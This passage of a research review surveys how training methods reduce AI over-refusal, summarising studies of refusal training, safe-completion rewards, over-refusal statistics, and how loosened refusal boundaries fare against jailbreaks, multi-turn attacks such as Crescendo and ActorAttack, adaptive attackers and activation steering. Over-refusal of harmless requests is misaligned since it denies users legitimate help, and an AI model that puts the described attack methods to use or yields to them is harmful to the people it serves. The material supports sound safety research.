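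Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation of a developer whose chat model already refuses too much. As a baseline for GOAL, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in the ordinary way on a mix of answers to borderline requests and refusals. The model then answered far more borderline requests and gave only a few more unsafe replies. However, the result comes from one older model, and the harmful prompts were not close counterparts of the borderline requests.

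## Does it matter how the model is taught to answer?

Changing the wording of the training replies, or what the reward measures, can greatly reduce over-refusal and usually changes harmful compliance by only a few percentage points. Developers often credit this improvement to teaching the model why to answer or refuse, instead of only which to do. The evidence for that is mixed, because much of the benefit seems to come from how the replies begin.

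### Rewarding the reply instead of the decision

Refusal training teaches a model either to answer or to refuse. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, also teaches it to give a partial answer when a general answer is acceptable but a detailed one would be dangerous.

Training starts with supervised examples. A reasoning model receives a request and the written policy that covers it, then picks one of three responses: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a short explanation and safer alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without the policy.

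In the reinforcement stage, the reward for each reply is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations of the policy get s = 0, and minor ones get something in between. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

For the shop owner who asks about shoplifting methods, a detailed guide to theft might have h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2 (all scores here are invented). An overview of common methods might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7, and a bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Training therefore favours the overview. Because the scores are multiplied, a reply with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. If they were added, it would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

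The reward also covers openly malicious requests, so if learning to help with dual-use requests made the model give harmful answers to malicious ones during training, those answers would lose reward. Training only on answers to borderline requests includes no such penalty.

### The controlled comparison, by intent

Yuan and colleagues trained two models in a setup similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The models had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe completions. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. A model grader sorted the prompts by intent, judged whether each reply was safe, and rated the safe replies from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

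The table shows how the safe-completion model differed from the refusal-trained one.

| Intent of the request | Share of safe replies | Helpfulness of safe replies | Severity of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Shifted from moderate towards low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | Shifted from moderate towards low or negligible |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | Less high-severity harm, more low-severity harm |

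On dual-use requests, the model became slightly more helpful and gave fewer unsafe replies. This suggests that teaching a model to help with such requests doesn't have to make it less safe.

The safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one in one category, malicious requests about illicit activity. This could happen if a habit of giving partial help spread to harmful requests, although the experiment can't show that this was the cause. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. They found that severe cases made up a smaller share of the model's unsafe replies. Adding mild failures would lower that share even if severe harm didn't fall, but they found the same shift towards milder harm when they counted all replies, including safe ones.

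The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks because the scale rewards more constructive refusals. It gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or more without giving the user any of the requested information.

Human ratings broadly agree with the automatic ones. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe replies. On a separate 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for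 helpfulness.

OpenAI's released models differed more. Among unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. Even in that pair, the supervised examples and the reward both changed, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone.

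### Is safety reasoning a rubber stamp?

Safe-completion training grades only the final reply. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also reward the reasoning before the reply. They argue that a model's reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

Kim and Kumar gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and scored the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning was usually harmless throughout. When it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. They conclude that the models' reasoning either avoids harmful readings of a request or follows them through to a harmful answer.

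This is weak evidence that the reasoning merely endorses a decision the model has already made. The prompts were harmful, as Kim and Kumar acknowledge, so there was little ambiguity for the reasoning to resolve. The link between harmful reasoning and harmful answers also suggests that the reasoning affects the answer. In a later test, they replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text written by another model. Qwen3-1.7B's answers to one set of harmful prompts then had an average safety score of only 0.610 out of 1. If the model had already decided how to answer, inserting different reasoning should have had little effect.

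### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar's method, SEAR, rewards a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. They hoped that a model which had worked through the harmful reading of a request would be better at telling whether the request was actually harmful. For a harmful prompt, the two rewards are

r_reasoning = min(M(z), 0.3) and r_answer = 1 − M(y),

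where z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and M is the highest harm score from an automatic moderation tool. The cap of 0.3 limits how much harmful reasoning can earn. On harmless prompts, the model is rewarded for being helpful and not refusing. These made up half the training data, and a tenth of them came from OR-Bench.

Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole reply did not work well. Suppose one reply earns 0.3 for harmful reasoning and 0.7 for a partly unsafe answer, and another earns 0 for harmless reasoning and 1 for a fully safe answer. Both total 1.0, so training on the total doesn't teach the model to combine the first reply's reasoning with the second's answer. In training, the reasoning kept getting more harmful long after the answers had become safe. The reasoning also became more harmful on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

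Leaving out replies whose answers were already as safe as possible had the opposite effect, and the reasoning became less harmful. Kim and Kumar then gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards. The training method compares eight sampled replies to the same prompt, using

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

and reinforces text with a positive A. SEAR calculates A separately for the reasoning and the answer. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful while the answers stayed safe.

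Kim and Kumar summarise their results in a score that combines S, the share of attacks on HarmBench prompts that the model withstood, with C, the share of borderline requests it answered from three test sets:

√((S² + C²) / 2).

SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of its answers, and 0.910 when trained on the sum of the two rewards. An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. Kim and Kumar report that SEAR over-refused less than the other models they compared.

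However, the combined score is flawed because it can favor a less balanced model. A model with S = 1.00 and C = 0.80 scores 0.906, while one with both at 0.90 scores 0.900. Each of the three trained models was also an average of the weights from four training runs, so the results don't show how much the score varies by chance. The model trained with the added rewards achieved almost half of SEAR's gain over answer-only training, despite the rewards' problems in training.

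SEAR also did best when its reasoning was replaced with harmful text, but only narrowly. On the two sets of harmful prompts, its answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.894 and 0.798 for the model with added rewards. The same moderation tool produced both these scores and the training reward, which could favour SEAR.

All the safety results apply to the final answer. In one example from Kim and Kumar, SEAR's reasoning contains a plan for blackmailing someone, although its final answer is a refusal. If users can read the reasoning, they get that help despite the refusal.

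### Reasons or opening words?

If a model needs to understand why it should refuse, training on reasons should work better than training on refusals alone. As the first section reported, Kim and Kim found much less over-refusal when the safety replies contained only a reason than when they also began with a stock refusal. Their other experiments suggest that the reasons only partly explain this difference.

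The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's compliance after training on the same harmful requests paired with different replies. OKTest is another set of pseudo-harmful requests, and MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful ones.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
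| Reason, with the refusal statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, in generic terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

After training on the refusal statement alone, the model answered 48% of XSTest's safe requests. Adding a reason after the statement lowered this to 39%, while putting the reason first raised it to 60% with nearly the same content. Starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, lowered the figure from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal, regardless of its wording. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply.

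The content of the reason still matters. When the training replies contained no refusal statement, the model answered 80% of XSTest's safe requests if the reasons named the requested action, and 66% if they referred only to "such a request". Naming the action also raised the figure for Mistral-7B, from 69% to 83%. This is the best support here for teaching reasons, because both sets of replies explained the refusal but only one connected the explanation to the request.

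Kim and Kim also tested whether refusal statements become associated with particular words. They assigned each of five models a different keyword (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot) and trained it on the 256 harmful requests. The training replies gave only reasons, except that replies to requests containing the model's keyword, about 51 per model, also included a refusal statement. They then gave each model 50 pseudo-harmful requests for every keyword.

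| Keyword in the test requests | Reasons only | Statement on this keyword | Statement on another keyword (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the keywords, compliance fell only when the statement had accompanied that word in training. The exception was "money". Compliance on its requests also fell to 42% in all four models trained on the statement with other words, so most of the 24-point drop was not specific to the keyword. Compared with the other-keyword models, the drops range from 6 to 16.5 points, or about three to eight requests out of 50. Compliance fell for every keyword, but the size of each drop is uncertain.

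Llama-3.3-70B both rewrote the training replies and judged the results. It agreed well with human reviewers about false refusals, and a check with GPT-5.1 supported the overall safety trend. The judge therefore probably doesn't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, but it could affect the small differences in harmful compliance. Kim and Kim also found the same trend with larger sets of safety data and after controlling for reply length, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the 256 examples.

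### Reflecting before refusing

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a short reflection about the request before the stock refusal. They fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. They paired the harmful requests with either a refusal alone or a refusal preceded by a reflection, written by the model itself or by GPT-4.

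Both kinds of reflection reduced over-refusal, and GPT-4's reduced it more. Llama-2-70B, for example, answered 64% of XSTest's safe requests after training on refusals alone and 96% after training with GPT-4's reflections. Si and colleagues also varied the share of refusals in Llama-2-7B's training data that came with a reflection. Over-refusal fell as the share rose, with no apparent loss of safety. When half the refusals had reflections, the model responded to a question about killing a Python process by first advising against it and then trying to help.

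The gain may partly come from delaying the refusal. A reflection moves the stock refusal phrase away from the start of the reply, and Kim and Kim found that this reduces over-refusal even when the reason stays the same. The models' own reflections may not have contained much of a reason. Si and colleagues prompted the models with five examples, all of which restated a harmless request, such as one for a children's game. Restating a request may be enough to help a model recognise that it is harmless, even if the reflection doesn't explain why a harmful request is wrong.

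Reflection can also help without further training. When Si and colleagues asked existing chat models to explain each request before answering it, Gemma-7B's compliance with XSTest's safe requests rose from 52% to 68%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 86% to 94%. Both models still complied with at most 1% of harmful requests.

### Harmful compliance at similar levels of over-refusal

A change in training might make a model answer more harmful requests simply because it makes the model answer more requests of every kind. The fairest way to test whether it matters how a model is taught is therefore to compare models that were taught differently but answer about the same number of borderline requests.

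Two of Kim and Kim's conditions led to similar levels of over-refusal. Averaged over the two pseudo-harmful sets, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63% of requests after training on generic reasons and 65.5% after training on the original reasons. Mistral-7B answered 74% and 76%. Harmful compliance on AdvBench differed by at most one point, but on MaliciousInstruct it was 2% with generic reasons and 6% with the original reasons for Llama, and 3% and 6% for Mistral. Generic reasons may therefore be slightly safer at a similar level of over-refusal, though differences this small could be due to chance. On four broader sets of harmful prompts, training on reasons alone gave an average harmful compliance of 20% for Llama and 15% for Mistral, both one point lower than when the refusal statement was included.

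The reflection experiment suggests more clearly that the form of the training answers can matter. The table shows the percentage of MaliciousInstruct requests that received a harmful reply, according to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content.

| Model | Refusal only | Own reflection, then refusal | GPT-4's reflection, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 1% | 3% | 1% |
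| Llama-3-70B | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Falcon-40B | 1% | 4% | 3% |

The models' own reflections slightly raised harmful compliance in all four. With GPT-4's reflections, the models answered more borderline requests than with their own, but gave fewer harmful replies. The reduction in harmful replies was less consistent on XSTest's harmful requests, where Falcon-40B did slightly worse with GPT-4's reflections than with its own. GPT-4 may also have passed on some of its own judgement about what is harmful, in which case the source of the reasons matters as well as their form.

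Kim and Kim, like Si and colleagues, started from base models and changed only how those models learned to refuse. Neither group trained a model to reverse refusals it had already learned. Their methods could still help a developer limit the spread of compliance to harmful requests. If a model learns fewer false refusals, later training has less to undo, and in the safety offset study, having less to undo meant less harm.

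## Does a loosened boundary give way sooner under attack?

A loosened boundary probably gives way sooner under attack, even if the model still refuses plainly stated harmful requests. The clearest evidence comes from steering a model's activations, not from training it on borderline requests. In the training experiments, the result depends on whether training shifts the boundary or sharpens it, and the two often look the same in tests on plainly stated requests.

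### A toy model of lost margin

Suppose each request has a score s for how strongly it triggers refusal, and the model refuses with probability

σ(w·s − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The weight w sets how steeply refusal rises with the score, and b sets where the boundary lies. The numbers are invented for illustration. A borderline request scores 1 and a harmful one scores 3, but an attack disguises the harmful request so that it scores 2. The last column shows the chance that the model answers the attacked request at least once in ten independent tries.

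| Model | Refuses borderline | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmful under attack | Answers attack within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (w = 2, b = 0) | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 17% |
| Shifted (w = 2, b = 4) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 99.9% |
| Sharpened (w = 4, b = 6) | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 72% |

Both changes fix over-refusal equally well, but the shifted model is much weaker under attack. The sharpened model refuses the plain harmful request exactly as often as the original, so a test using only plain requests would show no loss. Yet an attacker with ten tries now succeeds 72% of the time instead of 17%.

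A test on blatant requests would also miss the shift, because the shifted model still refuses about 99.8% of requests that score 5.

Originally, an attack had to lower the harmful request's score by 3 points before the model answered half the time. The shift reduces that margin to 1 point, and the sharpening reduces it to 1.5. Sharpening further, to w = 6 and b = 8, would bring refusal under this attack back to 98%. But if an attack lowered the score to 1, the harmful request would have the same score as the borderline one, and the model would have to treat both alike unless it used some other signal.

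The toy model also suggests a rough way to interpret real results. In the model, w equals the log-odds of refusing the attacked request minus the log-odds of refusing the borderline one. Shifting the boundary leaves this gap at 2, while sharpening the boundary raises it to 4.

### Safe on plain requests, unsafe under attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusal training can fail to carry over to reworded requests. An experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the 2024 paper that introduced WildJailbreak, shows how large the difference between plain and disguised requests can be. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, combined with different parts of WildJailbreak.

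The plain harmless requests in WildJailbreak are pseudo-harmful, and the adversarial harmless ones look like jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests and the refusal rate on harmless ones.

| WildJailbreak data added | ASR, plain (HarmBench) | ASR, adversarial | Adversarial harmless refused | Safe XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
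| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plain and adversarial harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Of the five models, the one trained on both kinds of plain request had the lowest attack success rate on HarmBench, and it would have looked the safest if tested only on plain requests. However, more than half of the adversarial requests still succeeded against it.

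Adding answers to plain pseudo-harmful requests to the training data did not make the model more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without these answers and 57.5% with them. This counts against the idea that such answers always make a model less robust. But most attacks already succeeded without them, so the model had little robustness to lose, and it had no earlier refusals for the answers to weaken.

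Training only on harmful requests made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, although it refused XSTest's safe requests about as often as before. It had apparently learned to refuse requests because they were written in the style of a jailbreak. Adding harmless requests to the training data removed nearly all of this over-refusal and raised the adversarial ASR by only 1.5 percentage points.

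The full mixture sharpened the boundary by the toy model's measure. If every unsuccessful attack counts as a refusal, the gap in log-odds of refusal between adversarial harmful and harmless requests was 3.9 with no safety data, 6.0 with harmful data alone and 8.2 with all four kinds. The test prompts came from the same process as the training data, which may make the result look better than it is. But the attack success rate on a separate set of jailbreaks written by people also fell, from 36.7% with harmful data alone to 14.0% with the full mixture.

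### Training on the attacks that work

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, using chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was harmful. A prompt's hardness was the share of its replies judged harmful.

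They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe replies, and used one of the model's own safe replies to each prompt as the training target. One copy of the model trained on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Two more copies also trained on an equal number of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, again with the model's own replies as targets. Control copies trained only on ordinary harmless requests.

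The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. It leaves out the longer control run, which gave similar results to the shorter one. ClearHarm is a set of clearly harmful prompts, and WildGuardMix contains adversarial ones. The column for jailbreak-shaped harmless requests gives refusal rates on two test sets.

| Training data | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | ASR, ClearHarm | Jailbreak-shaped harmless refused | Plain harmless refused |
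|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless | 12.8% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

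Training on adversarial requests alone made the model resist most of the WildJailbreak attacks, but also refuse about four in five harmless requests that resembled them. Mixing in an equal number of harmless requests reduced those refusals to 30–51%, still well above the original level. The success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks rose to 5.1–7.9%, roughly two and a half times the rate without mixing.

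The attack success rate on ClearHarm was at most 0.1% both with and without the harmless requests, while the rate on WildJailbreak more than doubled when they were added. A developer who tested only on clearly harmful prompts would have concluded that the harmless data did not make the model more vulnerable.

Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models' attack success rates (ASRs) remained well below the original model's on all three safety tests. The table doesn't support this for WildGuardMix, where the ASR was 3.2% originally, 2.9% after mixed training with the hardest half, and 4.4% with the random half. On that test, mixing in the hardest half of the harmless requests undid nearly all of the gain from adversarial training, and mixing in the random half left the ASR higher than it was originally.

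The log-odds gap suggests that training mostly moved the boundary. On the WildJailbreak tests, the gap was 3.3 in the original model, 2.1 to 2.2 after purely adversarial training, and 3.0 to 3.3 after mixed training. So the mixed models were no better than the original at telling harmful jailbreaks from harmless imitations. The calculation is rough because an unsuccessful attack is not always a refusal, and averaging over varied prompts can distort log-odds.

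Results for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B were similar. Purely adversarial training cut its WildJailbreak ASR from 20.1% to about 1%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks from 14–22% to 90–94%. With mixing, the ASR was 3.4–6.8% and the model refused 52–72% of those harmless requests. Here the gap in log-odds stayed below its original value.

The results here may differ from those in the WildJailbreak paper because its full mixture contained 200,000 safety examples, while the mixed runs here contained about 2,400. The starting models and training methods also differed, so the number of safety examples may not fully explain the contrast.

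Gupta and colleagues did not directly test reversing existing refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model initially refused in only 17.5% of its replies to the pool's harmless requests, and the researchers kept requests that it answered at least once in four tries. The harmless data therefore mostly stopped adversarial training from creating new refusals. The control with ordinary harmless data is also a reason for caution, because it raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 1.1% to 6.8% without teaching the model to answer anything unusual.

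### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also approach a harmful goal over several turns, so that each message looks fairly innocent. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared defences against three such attacks. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful replies no longer resemble the original ones, blocked most attacks but also made the models refuse many more harmless requests that look harmful. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports the same trade-off for circuit breaking on OR-Bench.

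Lu and colleagues tried to reduce this over-refusal in two steps. They first added borderline requests from OR-Bench with helpful answers, and trained the model to keep its original activations for them. They then added a separation loss,

max(0, cos(h_r, h_b)),

where h_r is the model's activations for a refusal of a harmful request and h_b is its activations for an answered borderline request. Training pushes this cosine similarity towards zero. The full method, with both steps, is X-Boundary.

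The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack. The over-refusal column averages the rates on XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest, four sets of pseudo-harmful requests.

| Model and defence | Over-refusal | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 9.4% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34% |
| Circuit breaking | 34.8% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| With borderline answers | 19.8% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 10% |
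| X-Boundary | 14.8% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 12.1% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 40% |
| Circuit breaking | 45.6% | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12% |
| With borderline answers | 28.2% | 13.5% | 30.0% | 14% |
| X-Boundary | 19.8% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 14% |

Whether borderline data weakens a model against attacks seems to depend on the model. In Llama-3-8B, training on borderline answers removed more than half of the over-refusal that circuit breaking had caused, without making the attacks more successful. In Mistral-7B, it also reduced over-refusal, but it raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%. Adding the separation loss reversed most of that increase and reduced over-refusal further.

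In an appendix, Lu and colleagues found that training on more borderline answers generally reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed. Without the separation loss, 500 of these answers almost cancelled the defence. For the main experiments, they tuned the number on a validation set, choosing 500 for Llama-3-8B, 200 for Mistral-7B and 50 to 100 for two Qwen2.5 models. The small losses in the table may partly reflect this tuning.

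Models again look safer when tested with plain requests than with attacks. After X-Boundary training, Llama-3-8B complied with 1.25% of HarmBench's requests when no attack was used, but ActorAttack succeeded 16.5% of the time. Unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often, because the researchers used ActorAttack to build the multi-turn training data.

Borderline answers and the separation loss also helped on different tests. In Llama-3-8B, training on the answers cut refusals on OR-Bench from 36.0% to 11.7%, as expected, since they came from the same collection. The separation loss then helped more on the handwritten XSTest requests, cutting refusals from 14.0% to 8.4%, so it may teach a distinction that applies beyond one style of request.

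### What an attack changes inside the model

The toy model assumes that an attack lowers the score that triggers refusal, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. Across six attacks, activation along the refusal direction fell substantially compared with the original harmful prompts, by as much as 83%. If training on borderline requests has already weakened this activation, an attack doesn't have to reduce it as much to prevent a refusal.

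But a model's refusal signal can weaken while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately for single requests. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for the same separation during conversations. They used GPT-4o to run three attacks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They made 20 attempts at each harmful goal, with up to ten turns per attempt.

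Husieva and Alvarez computed a harmfulness direction from matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals, then tested how well it separated new harmful goals from harmless ones. Separation generally improved in later turns and was best when the model's input included the whole conversation. Harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the directions that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that the attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

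But later turns may state the harmful goal more openly, which would make them easier for any reader to classify. The direction for success and failure is only a proxy for refusal, and the study did not test cause and effect by changing the activations. Husieva and Alvarez cite an earlier analysis of Crescendo in which the model's activations during its own replies drifted towards those for harmless content. That analysis covered five attacks on one model and used activations from different tokens, so both findings can be true.

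If models still detect the harm, X-Boundary's separation loss may work by making refusal depend more on that signal, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found a pattern that looks like a shifted boundary, although the models had undergone a fine-tuning attack rather than borderline training. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate harmful from benign prompts in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the damaged one. In 72 test conditions across six models, the probe still ranked the prompts fairly well, with an AUC between 0.750 and 0.995. But in 49 of them, it classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly when using its original cut-off.

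The probe's cut-off is not the model's own refusal boundary. Good separation is also weak evidence of safety, because base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. Still, the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones largely survived the damage, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

### Attackers who adapt

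Most of the evidence on borderline training comes from prompts chosen in advance. This is true of the main safety tests in Wang and colleagues' safety offset study, Chen and colleagues' GOAL experiments and López-Ávila and colleagues' political experiments. Gupta and colleagues and the WildJailbreak ablation included jailbreaks, but these were also chosen in advance. Gupta and colleagues also took only the model's most likely reply to each prompt, which can miss harmful replies that appear in repeated sampling.

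An adaptive attacker revises the prompt after seeing the model's reply, and can therefore search for that model's weaknesses. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested three such attacks, PAIR, TAP and CoP, on models already steered to refuse less. They computed a compliance direction from 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful reply, and added this direction to the model's activations for every request.

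Steering reduced refusals of 100 other harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2% to zero in Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B. It also made all three models comply with more of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, including Llama-3-8B, which had refused only two of the harmless requests to begin with. Compliance rose even without an attack and rose further when the attackers could adapt, with attack success rates reaching nearly 99% in some cases.

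Xiong and colleagues argue that steering erodes a safety margin by making the model less likely to open with a refusal and by moving its activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. This fits the shifted boundary in the toy model, since steering adds the same vector whatever the request. Training can affect some requests more than others, so it need not erode the margin as much.

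Learning to comply may not be the only cause. Steering the models to produce JSON, a structured data format, also weakened their safety, though this was unrelated to refusal. The harmless requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering borderline requests.

X-Boundary comes closest to combining borderline training with an adaptive attacker. In its Crescendo attack, another model adjusted its messages to the replies, while ActorAttack and RedQueen used conversations prepared in advance. When Lu and colleagues added borderline answers to circuit breaking, Crescendo's success rate stayed at 10% in Llama-3-8B and rose from 12% to 14% in Mistral-7B and from 12% to 16% in Qwen2.5-7B. The rates move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test cases per model, so these increases would amount to one or two extra successes. Because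 the models were learning a defence at the same time, the results don't show how an ordinary chat model would fare against such an attacker after training on borderline answers alone.

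## Do released models that refuse less also give more harmful answers?

In a 2024 comparison of 32 released models, those that refused fewer harmless requests usually refused fewer harmful ones too. In developers' documents from 2026, some newer models improve on both kinds of request, while others improve on one and get worse on the other. These results don't isolate the effect of training models to answer borderline requests, because developers change many other things between releases.

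### The 2024 comparison

Cui and colleagues ran models from eight families on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and its 600 toxic ones. They ranked the models by how often they refused each kind of prompt, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means that the rankings match exactly. Their result was 0.89, which for 32 models means that a model's two ranks typically differed by about four places.

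This correlation compares only how the models rank, so it doesn't measure how much safety a model loses. A model that refuses half as many harmless prompts as another, but only slightly fewer toxic ones, can rank the same number of places below it on both lists.

Comparing related models shows more clearly what changes between releases. The table shows the share of hard harmless prompts that each model refused, and whether Cui and colleagues found that refusal of toxic prompts rose or fell.

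| Models, older to newer | Hard harmless prompts refused | Refusal of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three releases | 57.4%, 38.4%, 12.7% | Fell, to 62% in the last release |
| Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 96.0%, 37.7%, 3.0% | Fell across the family |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro | 9.7%, 88.0% | Rose |
| Last GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 12.7%, 12.7% | Rose |

The first three rows fit the trade-off, but the last does not. GPT-4 Turbo refused exactly as many of the harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 family much safer. So a model can have a low rate of over-refusal without answering many harmful requests.

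The way the test was built could have inflated the correlation. Judge models sorted machine-written prompts into a harmless set and a toxic set. If they put harmless prompts in the toxic set, a model that refuses those prompts would look safer than it is. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that 100 of 1,000 prompts are toxic. At the reported error rates, the judges would flag 84 of those and 36 harmless ones, so 30% of the flagged prompts would be harmless before any further checks. But this probably explains little of the result, because the models' ranking on the toxic set had a correlation of 0.991 with their ranking on AdvBench, which other researchers wrote.

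The hard subset also exaggerates over-refusal. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts but 73% of the full set.

### Later comparisons

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared 29 models on FalseReject's test set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied fully with fewer than half of the requests, while Mistral-7B complied fully with 82.14%. All the prompts were harmless, so this comparison can't test whether the OR-Bench correlation holds for these models.

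Neither size nor general ability predicted the results. Llama-3.2-1B complied fully with 78.43% of the requests, while Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model from the same company, complied fully with 56.28%. The larger model had refused only 6.0% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so a model that seems permissive on one test can seem cautious on another. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a pool refused it, which puts every model in that pool at a disadvantage.

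Models also differed in how they avoided a full answer. In the Phi-4 family, about 30–40% of replies were safe but partial, compared with less than 15% for GPT-4o. A model can therefore refuse less often without giving more harmful detail, by giving more partial answers.

In 2024, Meta also plotted policy violations against false refusals for Llama 3 and several competing systems. It didn't name the competitors, so nobody outside the company can check whether the systems that refuse less also violate the policy more.

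### Successive models in developers' documents

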